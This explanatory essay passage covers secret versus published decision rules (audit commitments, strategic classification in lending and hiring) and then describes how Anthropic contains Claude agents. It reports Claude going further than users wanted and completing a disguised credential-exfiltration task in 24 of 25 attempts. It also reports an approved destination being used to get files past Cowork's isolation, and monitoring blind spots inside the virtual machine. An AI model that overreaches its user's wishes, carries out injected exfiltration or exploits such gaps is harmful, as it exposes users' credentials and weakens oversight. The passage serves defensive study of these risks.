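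An explanation doesn't prove that the company applied the same rule to everyone. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues describe how an enforcer could prove this and still keep the rule secret. It would work like this for tax audits:

1. Before it selects any returns, the agency publishes a *commitment* to its formula. This is like a sealed envelope, which hides the formula but prevents the agency from replacing it later. A hash of the formula together with a long random value can serve this purpose.
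2. The agency applies the formula to each return.
3. A taxpayer who is selected receives a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical demonstration that the formula in the envelope, applied to her return, really does select it. She can verify the proof but can't learn the formula from it.

If the agency also chooses some returns at random, it can commit to a secret random value in advance and combine that value with one it doesn't control, such as the result of a public dice roll. Nobody can then rig the selection, and outsiders can't predict it.

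This would catch an official who added a political opponent's return by hand. It wouldn't show that the formula was sensible or fair, because an agency can apply a bad formula consistently. An enforcer can also prove some facts about the formula this way, such as that it doesn't use the taxpayer's religion, but someone first has to state exactly what fairness requires. The proofs don't hide the decisions, so an agent with enough trials could still learn from those.

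### When secrecy makes a rule less accurate

Banks often hide their credit-scoring rules so that applicants can't game them. *Strategic classification* is the study of how to make good decisions about people who may change whatever the rule measures. In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, the bank first announces a rule designed to allow for how applicants will respond. Applicants then change their details if approval is worth more to them than what they must give up to make the change.

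Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose honest credit score is 50 or more. Anyone can add up to ten points through tricks such as opening extra credit cards, which don't make them more likely to repay. If the pass mark were 50, people with an honest score of 40 could get a loan. The bank therefore sets it at 60. Applicants with honest scores between 50 and 60 use the tricks to reach 60, and those with honest scores below 50 can't get that far. The bank makes no mistakes, although some qualified applicants have to go to unnecessary trouble.

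If the bank keeps the pass mark at 60 but hides it, applicants have to guess.

| Pass mark that applicants expect | What happens to qualified applicants between 50 and 60 |
|---|---|
| 60 | They all reach 60 and get a loan |
| 58 | Those below 58 stop at 58 and the others do nothing, so none gets a loan |
| 62 | Those at 52 or above aim for 62 and get a loan, but the others give up |

If applicants guess the cutoff two points too low, the bank rejects every qualified applicant in this range. Few of them have an honest score between 58 and 60, but most of the others raise their score to 58 because they expect that to pass.

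In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the *price of opacity* as the bank's error rate with a hidden rule minus its error rate with the same rule published. They prove that hiding the rule increases the error rate if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many applicants as the bank misjudges when the rule is public. Suppose the bank misjudges 5 out of 100 applicants when the rule is public, and hiding it changes the outcome for 12. At most 5 of those changes can correct old mistakes, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

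Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of hiding a lending rule, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper. Each simulated applicant saw the rule's decisions on a sample of other requests, guessed the rule from those and then changed their own details. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 examples. With that many examples, many applicants changed their details in the right direction but stopped just short of what the rule required.

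Secrecy did the most harm to applicants with little information. With the smallest samples, the rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule. Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's record of social ties to simulate applicants who learned only from their contacts. One applicant would have got a loan without changing anything. But the rule had rejected all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged it, changed her details and lost the loan.

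The experiment probably overstates the harm of secrecy somewhat. The bank used a rule designed for applicants who knew it. If the bank could predict what uninformed applicants would guess, it could choose a rule better suited to them, but such predictions are hard to make when each applicant knows something different. The experiment also simulated the applicants' behaviour and treated Prosper's own credit grades as the correct answers, though the grades may not match who actually repaid. In one artificial dataset, hiding the rule reduced the error rate.

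People also learn about hidden rules from earlier decisions, such as the previous year's admission cut-offs, which universities often publish. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study a decision-maker who is still improving a rule while applicants respond to a weighted average of its past versions. Each version counts γ times as much as the one after it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

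In the worst case, hiding the current version can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor of about

1/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9, that is a factor of ten. In other cases, the factor is the number of kinds of applicant who can make themselves look the same. Shao and colleagues assume that some rule in the decision-maker's set would make no mistakes and that the decision-maker doesn't randomise, so real losses could be much smaller.

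These findings are consistent with the advantages of changing a spam filter every night, because secrecy is more useful against agents whom the enforcer never wants to let through. A mail provider wants to stop every spammer, so it loses nothing when spammers respond to an outdated rule. A bank, however, wants to approve many of the people who are adapting to its rule, and it loses customers when they guess wrong.

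### Publishing a few possible rules

An enforcer can also reveal part of a rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a company that tells job applicants their interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Applicants good at both don't have to do anything. Those good at only one have to improve at the other, and some will decide it isn't worth the effort.

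Hikri and Rosenfeld consider an enforcer that publishes a list of possible rules and secretly uses one of them. They assume that people prepare for the worst case, so people change their details only if this guarantees success under every rule on the list. In a simulation designed to show the possible benefits, accuracy was 62.9% with a rule that ignored adaptation and 88.4% with the best single published rule. It rose to 94.5% when the enforcer published two possible rules and 99.2% when it published three.

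Hiding only the pass mark helps much less. It discourages some people from adapting, just as making adaptation harder would, but it can't raise the best accuracy an enforcer could achieve.

The amount of ambiguity also has to suit the rule. In a test using employment data from Alabama and simulated behaviour, Hikri and Rosenfeld first designed a rule for full disclosure, then published only a range for each of its weights. As they widened the ranges, accuracy quickly fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. When they designed the rule and the ranges together, accuracy rose as they allowed more ambiguity, then levelled off. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that regulators limit how much ambiguity a company may use and let it choose within that limit.

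The results depend on how cautious people are. An applicant who is willing to take a risk might study only algorithms, like the employee who doesn't mind risk. The company has to choose again for each round of interviews, like the employer with the coin.

### Limits that need no secrecy

Some limits work even if everyone knows about them. Bus companies can keep fares in a safe that the driver can't open, and posting a notice about it on the bus makes a robbery less likely. When an employer deducts income tax before paying wages, the employee can't spend that money and then fail to pay the tax.

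Anthropic describes taking this approach to AI agents in its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude. Training, instructions and classifiers influence what a model tends to do, but they sometimes fail. At the time, auto mode let through about 17% of the actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. Isolation limits what the model can reach, whatever it tries to do.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that looked routine but included a step that sent login credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the task in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and outside addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the attack.

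Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, has such limits. It runs code in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own files, which can access a folder the user has chosen and very little else on the real computer. The user's stored credentials stay outside the virtual machine, so code running inside can't leak them, however often an agent or an attacker tries. The machine gets a temporary credential with limited permissions, which Anthropic can cancel separately. The protection doesn't cover a password the user has saved in the chosen folder, and it would fail if an agent broke out of the virtual machine.

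This kind of limit works even if the agent knows about it, so the enforcer can describe it openly. Doing so can reduce attempts to get past it, as it did in Anthropic's Siren test when the instructions explained where the sandbox ended. Anthropic also published the code for Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders could inspect it.

### An approved destination that allowed too much

A hard limit stops only what its designers thought to exclude. Claude Cowork could send data only to approved destinations, including one that it needed in order to work. An outsider reported to Anthropic that an attacker could get files out by using a function of this destination that nobody had meant to make available. The check worked as designed and let the data through because the destination was approved.

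InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* explains that approving a destination gives access to every function it offers, although the designers had thought of the list as a set of safe places. A company that lets its courier go only to the post office has the same problem, because the courier can mail a stolen document from there to anyone. Anthropic responded by also checking whether each request to that destination belonged to the user's own session.

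Anthropic notes that the widely used isolation software in its products held up, while a part it had built itself failed. Older components have withstood many more attacks, so outsiders have had more chances to find mistakes in them. This is some evidence for publishing the design of a limit, although an outsider who finds a mistake may exploit it instead of reporting it.

### What isolation costs

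The safest arrangement Anthropic describes is also the most restrictive. In the ordinary chat product, Claude runs code on Anthropic's computers, in a temporary space with no access to the user's own files. Claude can do little damage there, but it also can't reorganise the user's documents or continue working in the same space the next day.

Strict isolation made Claude Cowork less reliable too. Claude originally ran entirely inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the product stopped working and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the user out of the virtual machine, but the code Claude executes still runs inside it. Anthropic also moved some add-on tools outside, because they needed to work with other programs on the computer, and let administrators decide which of these tools to allow.

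Isolating an agent can also prevent the people who are supposed to monitor it from seeing what it does. Many companies use security software that monitors every program on their computers, but this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of that activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

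Isolation can also make an agent more useful, because an agent inside a secure boundary needs less supervision. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%.

An agent needs some access to do its job, and a hard limit allows or blocks good and bad uses of that access alike. If Claude can edit a report, it can also ruin it. Cowork lets users make a folder read-only or prevent Claude from deleting files, but neither setting blocks only the bad edits. The user or a classifier still has to judge the edits, and an agent can learn from those judgements.
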